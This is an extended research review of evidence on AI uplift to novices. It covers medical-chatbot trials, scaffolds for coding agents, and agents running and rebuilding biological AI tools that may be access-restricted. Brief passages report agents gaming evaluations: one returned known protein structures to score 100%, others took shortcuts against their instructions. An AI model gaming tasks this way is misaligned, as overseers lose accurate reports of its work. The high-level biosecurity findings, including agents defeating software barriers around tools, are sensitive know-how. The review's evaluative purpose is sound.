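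The study was also small. Ten people produced all the results on the written sets, and most questions had two participants each, so one or two people with odd habits could have shifted the scores. Participants necessarily knew whether they had a model, and those who did may have tried harder or given up later. That would inflate the uplift over the internet group, but it would not explain why they scored below the models. Participants earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so someone with a strong purpose of their own might work harder to get the best out of a model.

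Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had tested models or practised prompt writing before, so they might have got more out of the models than ordinary novices would. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 people who used an AI assistant to solve security puzzles at a university hacking contest. Of those who knew little about hacking but had plenty of practice using AI for such puzzles, 64% reached middling or high scores. Of those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved one puzzle or none. The groups were small and people rated their own skill, but the difference is large.

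So it seems fairly clear that a gap exists, at least on some kinds of question, but its size is uncertain. Medicine provides much better evidence on where the loss happens.

### The Oxford trial of medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations they might face at home. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever source they would normally use. Most of the last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

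Given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without chatbots chose the right action just as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

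The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average, down from 95% when they had the whole description. Users then included a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. By these figures, more information was lost from model to user than from user to model.

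Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out some of the information needed, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Users also struggled to choose between suggestions. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users narrowed these down to about 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked at random.

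The drop from 95% to under 35% probably overstates how much worse users did with the models than the models did alone. An answer counted as correct if it named any relevant condition, so the models had more chances to be right if they listed more conditions than the users did. The question of what to do allowed only one answer, and the gap there was only about 12 percentage points. For Llama 3, it was too small to rule out chance.

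Some of the remaining loss may come from the conversation, because describing a case bit by bit in everyday language seems to lose information even when no human is involved. When Bean and colleagues repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 61% of the time, compared with 95% for a model that saw the full description. But the simulated patients did better than real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

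The trial tested models from 2024 and covered common conditions that many people know something about. The participants were imagining an illness, and people with real symptoms might try harder or panic. Rodriguez and colleagues found in the laboratory transcripts that the 2026 models cope better with vague questions, so those models might do better in such a trial too.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for a weakness in most medical tests of AI. These tests give the model a case that someone has already written up, so they skip the stage at which a patient works out what to mention. The same point applies to Zhang and colleagues' study, which gave novices well-formed questions written by specialists. A novice with their own project would have to work out what to ask, and could get far less out of the model as a result.

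### Experts lose capability too

A lack of training does not fully explain the gap. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials in which doctors used AI. In the first, access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, GPT-4 helped doctors make better treatment decisions, but they took longer and did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. The most recent, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), gave doctors the AI's opinion either before or after they formed their own. Doctors did better with either order than with conventional resources, but again showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

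People can also improve on a model's accuracy, particularly when the model is weak. In *ChatBench* (2025), people using GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%. When a model is strong, people have fewer of its errors to correct and more chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one. On this evidence, the gap between what models can do alone and what people get out of them could widen as models improve, unless models also get better at drawing information out of people and communicating their answers clearly.

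Given the doctors' results, an interface that lets novices get out of a model what it can do alone would probably help professionals too. A control that restricted such an interface would therefore hurt both groups.

### Has anyone changed only the interface?

The most direct test would be to randomly assign novices to different interfaces for the same model and score their work. No published study appears to have done this for a task relevant to misuse, though several come close.

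Tang and colleagues' hacking contest comes closest in subject. Contestants used three Claude models through a chat assistant, and the researchers also ran the models as agents on the same puzzles. The best agent ran for about four hours, cost less than $100, and would have come second among the human teams. Judging by the chat logs, poor prompts and missing context often held contestants back more than limits in the model's reasoning did. Many pasted in a whole puzzle with an instruction such as "solve this", and some of the weakest contestants kept asking again, hoping for a better answer.

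One complete beginner, though, asked the assistant to explain things, used the explanations to give it new tasks, and solved several puzzles. Everyone had the same interface, so some of the difference in results must come from how people used the assistant.

The contest also showed that the model limits what a better way of using it can achieve. The agent that scored 4,900 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 1,100 with the weaker Haiku 3.5. But contestants were not randomly assigned to chat or agents, and the agents had up to three attempts at each puzzle. The agents also had scaffolds, which are a bigger change than a new interface.

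*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest in which entries that used agents for some or all of the work also completed more of the puzzles that needed repeated testing. The contest did not randomly assign levels of automation, so stronger teams may simply have been more likely to use agents.

People with AI help sometimes do better than an AI agent working alone. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) compared three kinds of help with complicated software. People completed 100% of tasks correctly with guidance that appeared inside the program and 91.7% with a chat assistant, while an autonomous agent completed 79.2% correctly. The difference in accuracy between guidance and chat could be due to chance, but people were significantly faster with the guidance. People may have done better than the agent because they could see when something had gone wrong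 on the screen.

Bean and colleagues found that users leave out important details at the start of conversations. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a health chatbot that Google researchers built to ask for missing information. When an early version put its questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, only one of ten people answered them directly. A later version showed its questions and answers in separate columns, and in a randomised comparison 130 people rated it as more helpful than an ordinary chatbot. But the team had also retrained the model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the layout contributed. It also measured satisfaction, not whether people reached the right conclusion. A test of two layouts with the same model had only 12 participants, who were split.

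*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared a questionnaire with a chat interface, both using the same diagnostic engine. This is nearly the right design, but the study looked back at existing users, and people who prefer chatting may differ from those who prefer a form. The researchers also work for the company that makes the product.

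A proper experiment could use Zhang and colleagues' approach with harmless questions. Researchers would randomly assign novices to use the same model through a plain chat window, an interface that asks for missing details, or an agent that carries out most of the task. They would also score the model alone. To avoid the preformulation gap, they should give participants a goal and let them work out the questions. If scores rose towards the model's own with each easier interface, restricting those interfaces could prevent novices from using much of the model's capability. If scores barely changed, the obstacle would be the novices' judgement, and the restrictions would mostly inconvenience legitimate users.

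## How much of an agent's performance comes from the tooling around the model?

An agent handles much of the work that novices do badly in a chat window. If its ability to do this comes mostly from the scaffold around the model, limiting who gets good scaffolds could keep novices from using much of the model's capability. If it comes mostly from the model, such limits would achieve little, because anyone with access to the model could write a crude scaffold and get similar results.

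In routine programming, an agent's performance now seems to come mostly from the model. Strong models often do about as well in a very simple scaffold as in a commercial product. But there are large exceptions, and almost all the tests leave out the user.

### How a scaffold works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can't open a file or run a program by itself, so the scaffold does that for it and sends back the results.

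Suppose a user has a small program that adds up household bills, and the total is wrong whenever a bill is over £999. The user describes the problem in one sentence. The scaffold adds standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line, and sends everything to the model.

In the first turn, the model replies with a command to list the files in the folder. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to its record. In the second turn, the scaffold sends the whole record back, and the model replies with a command to open the file that reads the bills. The program in that file stops reading a number at a comma, so it treats "1,200" as 1. In the third turn, the model writes a corrected line and the scaffold saves it. In the fourth, the model runs the program on some test bills, and the total is still wrong because one bill has a pound sign. The model fixes that in the fifth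 turn and tests the program again in the sixth. In the seventh, it replies that the job is done, and the scaffold stops the loop.

People can run the same loop by hand from a chat window. They paste in the file, copy the correction back, run the program and paste in the next error. A programmer would find this tedious, but someone who has never run a program might not get past the first step. The scaffold therefore helps the novice more, because it supplies a skill they lack rather than just saving them time.

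The loop can also make agents expensive. The model keeps no memory between calls, so a simple scaffold sends the whole record every time. If the first message is 2,000 tokens long and each turn adds 1,000, ten turns use 65,000 tokens of input. If each turn adds 5,000, perhaps because the scaffold includes whole files instead of extracts, ten turns use 245,000.

Some scaffolds do more than run the plain loop. Of the two that METR uses for most of its tests, ReAct is just that loop, while Triframe adds a step before each action in which extra copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them. Among commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex is close to the plain loop, but Anthropic's Claude Code can also start helper agents to search code or plan the next steps.

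Besides letting a model check its work, a loop may help it complete a whole procedure. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model able to carry out each step may still be unable to complete the procedure by itself. Its experiments used simple problems, such as matching brackets and a maze-like puzzle game.

### Where scaffolds made a large difference

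In late 2024, a better scaffold could improve an agent's performance more than a newer model could. UK AISI tracked results on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from public software projects. It compared the strongest model of the day in a plain ReAct loop with the strongest model in the best scaffold built outside AISI. When the gap was widest, the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Even the newest models in the plain loop did not match the previous generation's best agent.

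More recent results show signs of convergence, but AISI can't tell whether this is because scaffolds are becoming less important, scores are approaching the top of the scale, or scaffold builders haven't caught up with the latest models.

AISI also spent two weeks improving the scaffold for its own hacking tests, changing the model's instructions and giving it more tools. The same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that the old one needed.

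The largest gap for a recent model comes from a test of whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the authors' code. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, ran several models in different scaffolds on 39 such tasks:

| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51% | 100% |
| OpenCode | 85% | 82% |
| The developer's own (Codex or Claude Code) | 95% | 92% |

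The models' reasoning-time settings varied slightly, but not enough to explain a 44-point gap. CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 often gave up on running the original code and tried to read the answer off a graph, which worked only about half the time. It rarely did this in Codex.

GPT-5.4 solved each of the 39 tasks with at least one scaffold. This suggests that the model was capable of solving all of them and that the scaffold determined how much of that capability it showed. Luck probably contributed too, since a model given several attempts at a task will sometimes succeed by chance.

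Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison of five models in three scaffolds, with preregistered hypotheses. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% in a scaffold with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles.

That 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in the provider's service. If those attempts count as wrong answers, Opus's largest gap between scaffolds is 14 points. The plain loop also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so the result doesn't show that the extra roles caused the gap. But tools are part of a scaffold, so the gap still counts as an effect of the tooling.

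Biology tests have a similar problem. *Same Biology, Different Scores*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), presents pairs of tasks with the same scientific content, where only one task in each pair requires the model to run code. Some models scored close to the maximum on the tasks without code but close to zero on those that required it. The ranking of models could also flip depending on whether the test required code.

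The evidence is preliminary, with nine tasks and only two matched pairs. But a low score on a test that requires code doesn't prove that a model lacks the biological knowledge. A scientist who can run the code could still use what the model knows, and so might a novice with a better scaffold. Giving models tools also made some refuse tasks they had answered without tools. The usual multiple-choice tests don't separate refusals from wrong answers, so a safeguard can look like a lack of capability. Code tools sometimes lowered scores on tasks that were mostly reasoning.

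### Where scaffolds made little difference

In February 2026, METR compared two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, with its own default scaffolds. It measured time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete about half the time. METR recalculated each comparison on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat the plain ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

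METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens in case it had run short, and the result barely changed. However, METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may work much better in Codex. METR doubts that switching models would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller improvement could matter.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, an ICML workshop paper, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three free scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in the Goose scaffold and 50% in each of the other two. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others.

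Token use varied far more. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens for each task solved, and OpenCode used 1.15 million, about 40 times as many. OpenCode took only slightly more turns, so most of the difference probably came from how much text it sent in each turn. Some may also come from how the scaffolds count tokens.

A 40-fold difference in tokens may not be a serious barrier for people with little money. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, solving a task would cost about 3 cents with Goose and $1.15 with OpenCode. The difference matters more for long tasks. In AISI's hacking tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the same hypothetical price, a single attempt could cost $50 under the higher limit.

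Vats and Golev tested only 50 tasks, so they could have missed a substantial difference in success rates. The confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from zero to 18 points. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) provide more precise evidence from 642 programming tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They compared mini-swe-agent, which gives the model only a command line, with two scaffolds that add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The difference in success rate between each model's best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models.

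Those scores were mostly above 90%, which left little room for a better scaffold to help. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in one scaffold and 32 in another, while the two stronger models still varied by no more than four tasks. Even Inkling did not always benefit from extra tools, as it did better in the simple scaffold than in one of the two fuller ones.

### Why the results differ

Some of these studies could not have found a large effect. Vats and Golev compared three complete scaffolds, all of which could run commands and show the model the results, so their comparison doesn't show how well a model would perform without one.

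That doesn't explain why AISI found a gap of almost 40% in late 2024 and METR found none for Opus 4.5, because both used a plain ReAct loop as a baseline. One likely reason is that models have improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of programming tasks depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%, even though that range covers two models.

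Tuning is another possible reason. AISI used the best available scaffold for SWE-bench, a well-known public test, and Nadgir and colleagues warn that developers adjust prompts, tools and time limits after seeing how their agents fail on such tests. METR ran two products, as sold, on its own tasks. Some of the 40% gain may therefore have been specific to SWE-bench.

Choosing a scaffold that doesn't suit the model can still hurt performance, as GPT-5.4's results in CORE-Agent show. An experienced user might notice and switch scaffolds, but a novice would probably conclude that the model couldn't do the task. A product that pairs each model with a suitable scaffold therefore spares novices a choice they would struggle to make.

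None of these studies measured performance without any scaffold, when the user has to run the loop by hand, which is the comparison that matters for a novice. The university hacking contest came closer but did not use random assignment.

### What an agent's score leaves out

An agent's benchmark score is a poor measure of how much skill its user needs, because the agent usually works from instructions written by specialists. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking and repairing the tasks, many of which had instructions that left out something the hidden tests required. Every agent had previously failed 18 of the 27 tasks whose instructions the engineers repaired. After the repairs, all the frontier agents solved 15. People judging their own program don't have hidden tests, so their instructions can be less exact. But they still have to explain what they want, and a novice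 may not know which details matter.

Someone also has to install the scaffold. Two of the three scaffolds that Dan and colleagues compared would not install on some test systems until the researchers repaired those systems. The repairs were a small nuisance for the researchers, but many novices would have given up.

Scaffolds with similar scores can also fail differently, in ways that matter more to novices than to experts. In Vats and Golev's tests, Goose tended to stop when it got stuck. OpenHands-SDK more often returned a plausible but wrong solution, an error that novices are less likely to notice.

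METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as it goes, whereas METR's own tests run with no one present. GPT-5 in Codex ended many of these runs by offering to do more work, even though there was no user. This difference could explain why programmers' experience differs so much from METR's result. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from those two products rather than better models. That claim and METR's result could both be right if the products mainly made it easier for people to direct the models and check their work.

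A product can make an agent usable by many more people without changing the best score the agent can achieve. Suppose 1,000 people want an agent to do a task, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time for anyone who can set it up. If only ten of them can install and run a command-line scaffold, about six will succeed. If a company then releases an app that 500 of them can use, about 300 will succeed, but a benchmark would show no change because the success rate is still 60%.

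The numbers are invented, but companies are making this kind of change. Anthropic has developed Claude Code into Cowork, a product for people who aren't software developers, according to Towards AI's *TAI #191*. Nobody appears to have measured how much more novices can do with Cowork than with a chat window.

### Does capability become usability?

Restricting easy-to-use agents would make little sense if each new model made the restrictions easier to get around. There is reason to expect this, because stronger models may need simpler scaffolds and less skilled users, and may be able to build the scaffolds themselves. In the chain of four conditions, a rise in *c*, the model's capability, would also raise *e* and *x*, the user's share of the work. Controls aimed at usability would then work only temporarily, and developers would have to restrict the model itself.

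The evidence on scaffolds is mixed. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested ten models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a much fuller scaffold. For Qwen models fixing bugs, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6 percentage points with the weakest model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among DeepSeek's models, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, which solved 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. Apparently, a model must be fairly capable to benefit from a complicated scaffold, but the benefit fades once it can do the task without one.

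On more open-ended work, stronger models benefited more from the fuller scaffold. When writing a whole program from scratch, only the newest Qwen and DeepSeek models consistently did better in OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that bug fixing follows a fairly fixed routine, and that developers may have trained their models specifically for it. All the models ran with reasoning modes off, so the pattern might differ in normal use.

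Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier GAIA questions, this held for Anthropic's models, again excluding attempts affected by the service fault. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, the smallest, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the largest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively. Starace also ran these models without their reasoning modes.

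Together, these results suggest that once a kind of task becomes routine for a model, a plain loop is enough, but that an elaborate scaffold may still matter a great deal on tasks at the edge of what the model can do. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that for any task and model there is a minimum scaffold that works well enough, but it doesn't measure that minimum.

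The evidence that stronger models require less skill from users is thinner. Nadgir and colleagues randomly assigned people to reproduce published results with or without an agent running GPT-5.4. Sessions without the agent took about twice as long, and in 19 of the 25 sessions with it, the agent did all the work after some initial setup. However, the five participants were co-authors with master's degrees in data science, and they had a prepared prompt and a computing environment that their team had built for the purpose. These experts had little left to do once the agent was running, which suggests that novices might manage too, but the study did not test novices.

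The Oxford medical trial found that some of a model's performance was lost when people used it. An agent that runs its own tests can avoid some of this loss because it doesn't depend on the user to recognise a correct answer. This works best when a computer can check the result, so it helps less with laboratory work.

There is some direct evidence that models can build scaffolds. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studies strong models that build scaffolds for weaker ones. *Harness Engineering* describes a system that started with only a command line and improved its own scaffold until it solved 71.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. The deliberately minimal Mini-SWE-agent reportedly scores about 74% or more on the same test.

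The argument that capability becomes usability is therefore strongest for routine programming, where better models seem to have reduced the need for elaborate scaffolds. It is weaker for difficult or open-ended tasks, and the studies of scaffolds hardly address what novices can do. It also does not apply to *s*, the chance that the service lets a particular user have the help, because a company can still refuse a dangerous request even if its model is very easy to use.

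The bigger difficulty with controlling scaffolds themselves is that good ones are easy to copy. Anyone can download Mini-SWE-agent, which is advertised as a 100-line agent. Hu and colleagues added five common features to it, such as file tools and specialised helpers, and recovered about four-fifths of Claude Code's advantage in writing whole programs. Restricting a commercial agent would hardly slow down a programmer who had access to the model. It could stop people who can't set up even a simple scaffold, but only until an ordinary chatbot can guide them through the setup.

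## Can agents run specialist biological software for people without the training?

Agents do best at ordinary programming, where they can usually run the program and see whether it works. Biological software is harder, because a tool can run without errors and still design a useless protein. Agents are fairly good at picking a suitable tool and running it, and they can rebuild some tools from a published description. But no published study appears to have measured what a novice can achieve with an agent, and it is still unclear how well agents can tell a good design from a bad one.

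Biological AI tools are specialist models trained on biological data. AlphaFold, the best known, predicts the shapes of proteins. Other tools design new proteins or predict what a mutation will do. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND report, cite an index of more than 1,100 tools released since 2019. Using one has normally taken an expert, who has four jobs to do:

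- **Choosing the tool.** Many tools do similar things, and the wrong one may give an answer that looks reasonable.
- **Preparing the data.** Each tool needs its input in a particular format, sometimes drawn from several databases.
- **Running the code.** Many tools have no convenient interface, so users have to install them, choose settings and deal with errors.
- **Judging the output.** Many designs would not work in reality, so specialists discard most of them and test the rest in a laboratory.

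Many specialist biological tools are highly capable but hard to use. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* notes that much widely used research software began as code that a small academic team wrote for a single paper. Such teams seldom have spare engineers to make their software easy to use.

A coding agent could plausibly take over the first three jobs, but judging the output is different. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, which covers the same OpenAI report, says much of the scientists' work shifted from writing code to checking results. Checking is probably what a novice is least able to do.

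### RAND's test of seven models

Until recently there was little evidence on this. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on language models and biological tools and found it at an early stage and often speculative. Lee and colleagues mention an older OpenAI test in which o1 failed every attempt at a task involving AlphaFold, while a specially trained version of GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time.

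Lee and colleagues tested seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6. They first tested how well the agents chose tools. Of the 61 questions, 32 asked which tool performs a particular function, and 29 described a project with a specific biological goal. The agents could search the web and answered each question twice, once by choosing from a list of 53 tools and once by naming a tool themselves.

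Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the questions about functions when they had the list, and all did slightly worse without it. Guessing from the list would score about 2% on a question with one right answer. On the questions about projects, many scores were between about 30% and 70%.

Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. Lee and colleagues wrote the two sets of questions separately, so the project questions may have been harder. The project questions are still the better guide to what would happen with a novice, because someone who can name the function they need has already done some of the expert's work.

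The second part of the study tested whether agents could run two tools, one that makes predictions about viral proteins and one that designs proteins. The agents received each tool's code and had to give a basic demonstration of the tool, with ten attempts at each version of the task. Many agents succeeded often, but few succeeded every time.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused most of the work on viral proteins, or a filter blocked it, so the study provides little evidence of what two of the strongest models could do with those proteins. On a harmless protein, the open-weight models did about as well as the hosted ones, but the task was too simple to show whether the hosted models would do better at serious design work.

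Many of the failures came from small mistakes in data handling or calculation. Grok 4.3 often decided that its computer was too weak to run the design tool, although its instructions said otherwise, and did something simpler instead. A user could probably have corrected this with one message. Lee and colleagues think a diligent person new to the tool could prevent many such failures by asking follow-up questions, but they did not test this.

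A novice could also run the agent several times and compare the answers. If an agent is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least two of three runs give the right answer. But in RAND's study, Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly made the same error in handling the data for the harmless protein, and runs that share an error can agree on a wrong answer. Comparing runs also works only when there is a single right answer, as there was for the prediction tool. It wouldn't work for protein design, because two good designs can look quite different.

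Lee and colleagues did not check whether any of the designed proteins would work, and they told the agents to treat the task as a demonstration. The study therefore covers choosing a tool, preparing data and running code, but barely covers judging the output.

### More biological detail did not reliably help

Lee and colleagues wrote three or four versions of each prompt for running the tools, to imitate users with different amounts of expertise. The shortest gave only the essentials, and each longer version added biological information. If the user's knowledge of biology mattered a great deal, success should have risen with each version.

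More detailed prompts helped only sometimes. They made no consistent difference with the prediction tool. With the design tool, they clearly helped on the harmless protein, where one added fact prevented a common error. On a viral protein, the agents did noticeably worse as the prompts became more detailed. Lee and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted the agents from other data they needed. The strongest models' refusals also make the viral protein result harder to interpret.

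Agents may already supply the biological knowledge that users lack, which would be good for novices but worrying for biosecurity. If so, *e*, the chance in the chain of four conditions that the user gets the help out of the model, would depend much less on the user's training than it did in the medical and laboratory trials.

The result gives only limited support for this. The agents mostly failed at handling data and working unattended, but the added detail was mostly about biology, so it often addressed the wrong problem. A user with engineering experience might have helped more. Lee and colleagues conclude that even experts may find it hard to predict what information an agent will need.

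Experts can also notice when an intermediate result looks wrong, stop the agent and have it try again. Each attempt in the study started from a single prompt with no follow-up, so the experts' knowledge could help only if it was in that prompt. The Active Site transcripts suggest how much such corrections could matter, since many of the novices followed bad advice that an expert might have questioned.

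Even the shortest prompt was not really a novice's, because RAND's researchers wrote it and identified the protein by its exact database reference. Someone without training might not know which protein to ask about, let alone where to look it up. Lee and colleagues assumed a user with a life sciences background but no experience with these tools, and they acknowledge that real users may write quite different prompts.

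The samples are also small. An agent with a long-run success rate of 70% will usually succeed between five and nine times in ten attempts, so a difference of two or three successes between prompts could easily be chance.

No novices took part, so the study can't show how much they would achieve, or how much less than experts. To find out, researchers could give novices and experts the same agent and goal, and let them write their own prompts and decide when the result was good enough.

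### Agents against trained biologists

In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio, compared eight AI models with human experts who worked without AI. The experts had doctorates in biology or equivalent experience, plus at least two years of programming in Python. The three tasks were planning how to assemble pieces of DNA, programming a laboratory robot, and solving a problem related to the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders.

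The experts averaged 0.33, 0.20 and 0.22 out of 1 on the three tasks. Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three, but the models' scores exclude refusals. Three models refused every attempt at the supplier task, so that comparison covers only the other five, one of which refused more than 90% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on DNA assembly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got one on the robot task. The models did worst on the supplier task, for which no published method exists. Agents therefore seem best at carrying out existing written procedures. That could help novices a great deal, because they may be able to find a published method but not follow it. It is less useful to someone attempting something new.

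The experts' scores may understate what they can do. Between 9 and 13 people completed each task. They had at most five hours, and they earned $200 per completed task. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that differences in motivation and coding skill affected the results. Every task involved programming, the area in which the agents most consistently outperformed the experts.

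So the gap partly reflects how well biologists write code. It is still relevant, because having to write code is one of the things that keep people from using biological tools. But it suggests agents could help a trained biologist who programs badly at least as much as a complete novice, who would still lack the biology needed to judge the result.

Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. A human assistant gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the supplier's instructions and photographs of the robot, loaded the programs the model wrote, and sent back any error messages. All three experiments produced the intended DNA. A robot could spare a novice some of the handwork that was difficult at Active Site, but in these experiments somebody still had to set up the robot and tell the model where the materials were.

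SecureBio warns that the tasks cover only a narrow part of the work needed to obtain and use a dangerous pathogen. In its view, the results do not show that AI has definitively made biological weapons easier to develop.

### Altering and building tools

Righetti and colleagues argue that, besides running existing biological tools, agents can help people alter them and build new ones, which could add to the danger. Someone might, for example, retrain a public tool to restore an ability that its developers had tried to leave out. The researchers' case study, which an AI engineer without biology training carried out over a weekend, was an example of this, and they judged the actual risk to be low.

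If agents make such changes easy, they will weaken safeguards that work only because changing a tool takes skill. One such safeguard is leaving certain data out of training. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found this effective but not necessarily durable. Developers might instead try to stop agents from using their tools at all, but *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that the software barriers it tested were ineffective against current agents.

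The Frontier Model Forum also warns that an agent and a tool together may have capabilities that are not apparent when testers evaluate either one alone.

### Can an agent rebuild a restricted tool?

Developers who decide that a tool is too dangerous to release publicly can use managed access, providing it only to users whose identity or purpose they have checked. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, proposes tiers of access based on how risky each tool is. It also covers who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify them. Managed access gives developers a basis for overseeing how people use the tool after they get it.

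Restricting access to a biological AI tool works only if people the developer turns away can't get an equivalent tool elsewhere. Developers often publish a paper about a tool even when they keep the code private. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built with SecureBio, of whether a coding agent can make a working copy of a tool from such a paper.

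*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Four agents tried to rebuild selected functions of three tools: a closed-source tool for designing molecules, the public protein design tool ProteinMPNN, and RFdiffusion3, a much more complex public tool. The agents had no internet access, but for each tool they received the training data, either the abstract or the full text of its paper, and 12 hours on one graphics processor. The table shows each copy's score on one measure as a percentage of the original tool's score, averaged over three attempts with the full paper.

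| Agent | Closed molecular tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101% | 110% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91% | 100% (looked up known structures) |
| Kimi K3 | 99% | 92% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100% | 77% | 18% |

The agents' versions of the simplest tool matched the original, and their versions of ProteinMPNN came close to the original or outperformed it. None clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol got its high score by returning known protein structures instead of building a tool that designs new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempt reached 60%, but its proteins lacked a structural feature that nearly all the original tool's designs had.

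The average cost per attempt ranged from about $13 for the simplest tool to $31 for RFdiffusion3. Rebuilding such tools used to take far more effort. Muthupandiyan and colleagues note that dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, which retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch.

Giving the agents only the paper's abstract instead of the whole paper made little difference. On ProteinMPNN, they averaged 85% with the abstract and 92% with the whole paper. On the closed tool, they did about equally well with either. A developer who wanted to prevent copying might therefore have to publish almost nothing, which would make it harder for other scientists to check and build on the work.

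Muthupandiyan and colleagues attribute the scores above 100% to the agents knowing which measure to aim for, so the high scores don't mean that the copies were as good as the originals. For the closed tool, the measure was whether the molecules were chemically valid, which is necessary but far from sufficient for them to be useful.

Some agents may also have memorized the public tools during training. An automated check found possible signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts to rebuild ProteinMPNN, but in only 3 of 24 for the closed tool. The closed tool is therefore a better guide to how agents would do with a restricted tool, although it was also the easiest to rebuild.

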